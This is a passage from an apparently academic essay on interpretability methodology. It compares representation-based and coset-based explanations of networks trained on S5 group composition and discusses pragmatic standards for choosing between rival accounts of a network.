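Networks trained on group composition are a good test case because researchers have trained many of them and proposed two accounts of how they work. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The group S5, for example, consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements a and b, the network must output the single rearrangement, ab, that has the same effect as doing b and then a.

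Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks using representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each operation in such a way that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). On their account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹) )

Here c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab. Each group has a short list of basic representations, and a network can use several at once. For S5 they include the sign representation, which assigns 1 or −1 to each permutation, and the standard representation, which assigns a 4×4 matrix to each.

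Chughtai and colleagues trained two network designs on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, and the account fitted every network. The details varied, however. Over 50 seeds for S5, the networks most often used two representations, typically sign and standard, but some used others or more than two. One of the basic representations of S5 never appeared. The researchers took these results as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

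Stander and colleagues (2023) described such networks as using a different algorithm, based on cosets. A coset is a set of related operations, such as the 24 rearrangements in S5 that send the first object to the third place. Wu and colleagues (2024) then tried to reconcile the two accounts.

To see whether recurrence could choose between them, it helps to build a simple coset circuit by hand. Give it one hidden unit for every choice of three places i, p and k, which makes 125 units:

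h(i, p, k) = ReLU( [b sends i to p] − [a sends p to k] )

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so each unit depends only on which coset a is in and which coset b is in. The score for an answer c is minus the sum of h(i, p, k) over all i and p, where k is the place c sends i to.

For each object i, the only unit in this sum that can fire is the one whose p is where b sends i, and it fires if a does not then send p to k. The score is therefore minus the number of objects that c puts in a different place from ab. The right answer scores 0, and every other answer scores −2 or lower.

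This circuit can be put through the same kinds of tests that Chughtai and colleagues used on their main S5 network, which had 128 hidden units:

| Test | Trained network | Coset circuit built by hand |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the input weights the representations explain | Nearly all, using sign and standard | All, using standard and a constant |
| How much of the variation in scores the traces explain | 84.8% | 100% |
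| How much hidden activity consists of the predicted terms in a, b and ab | 88% for the "standard" units | 86% |
| Effect of removing the terms that depend only on a or only on b | None | None |
| Effect of removing the terms in ab | Severe loss of performance | Every answer gets the same score |

The coset circuit passes because its score differs only by a constant from the trace of the standard representation. The trace is the number of objects that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus 1, and the score is the number of objects that c and ab put in the same place, minus 5. The coset circuit differs from the trained network in one detail of the third test, where terms in ab make up about 5% of its hidden activity, compared with 11% in the trained network's "standard" units. But this difference depends on the particular circuit and would not rule out coset circuits in general.

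These tests would give much the same results if the trained networks used cosets, though none of this shows that they do. Repeating the tests on another 50 seeds would only add results that either account could explain, so on this evidence recurrence gives no reason to prefer one account over the other.

The accounts may not be full rivals, either. A 5×5 matrix can represent a rearrangement, with a 1 wherever the rearrangement sends an object from one place to another. Adding up the coset circuit's units for a given i and k gives 1 minus an entry in the product of the matrices for a and b. So the circuit both multiplies matrices and works by checking cosets.

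The two accounts conflict only if we make them more specific. Suppose that under one account the hidden units respond to arbitrary mixtures of matrix entries, and under the other they respond only to which coset a rearrangement belongs to. A researcher could distinguish the two by listing the weights from all 120 rearrangements into one hidden unit. In the coset circuit, the weights for the input *a* take only two values, whereas an arbitrary mixture could give every rearrangement a different weight. This test needs only one network, and we would learn more from it than from repeating the earlier tests on many networks.

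### When a unique account may be unnecessary

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to the problem of rival accounts. If an account correctly predicts what a network will do and what happens when someone intervenes on it, perhaps it doesn't matter whether another account does so too. Physicists, for example, can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which make the same predictions, without deciding which is true.

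Interpretability researchers have used the same defence. As Méloux and colleagues recount, critics of one popular search method argued that its interventions could activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied in part that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* separates "pragmatic" interpretability, which aims at useful interventions, from "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of the mechanism.

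The reply is reasonable if the person using an account can say which interventions matter. Someone who wants to stop InceptionV1 from responding to curves could silence the full curve detectors, and K and K′ make the same prediction about the result. If they wanted to silence the early curve detectors instead, they would need to know which account was right, because under K′ the full detectors would keep firing. The pragmatic standard would then require an experiment that also helps settle which account is true.

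An account of a network needs to predict the results of more than one kind of intervention. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for new questions. But the neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the question, and replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing. The hypothesis that these neurons store facts about capitals would have correctly predicted the effect of zeroing them but not the effect of replacing their values.

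An account of the curve circuit could go wrong in the same way. If the early curve detectors contributed a roughly constant amount to a full detector's response, setting them to zero would weaken that response even though they carried no information about curves. Replacing their activations with values from other images would reveal the mistake. An account that passed both tests would be safer to use, even if other accounts passed them too.

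Recurrence can be a good practical reason to choose an account. A researcher who has to edit curve detectors in twenty networks could reasonably prefer an account that predicts the results in all of them to a more accurate one that applies only to InceptionV1, because the broader account would save a lot of work. Someone who wants to know how InceptionV1 detects curves should choose the more accurate account.
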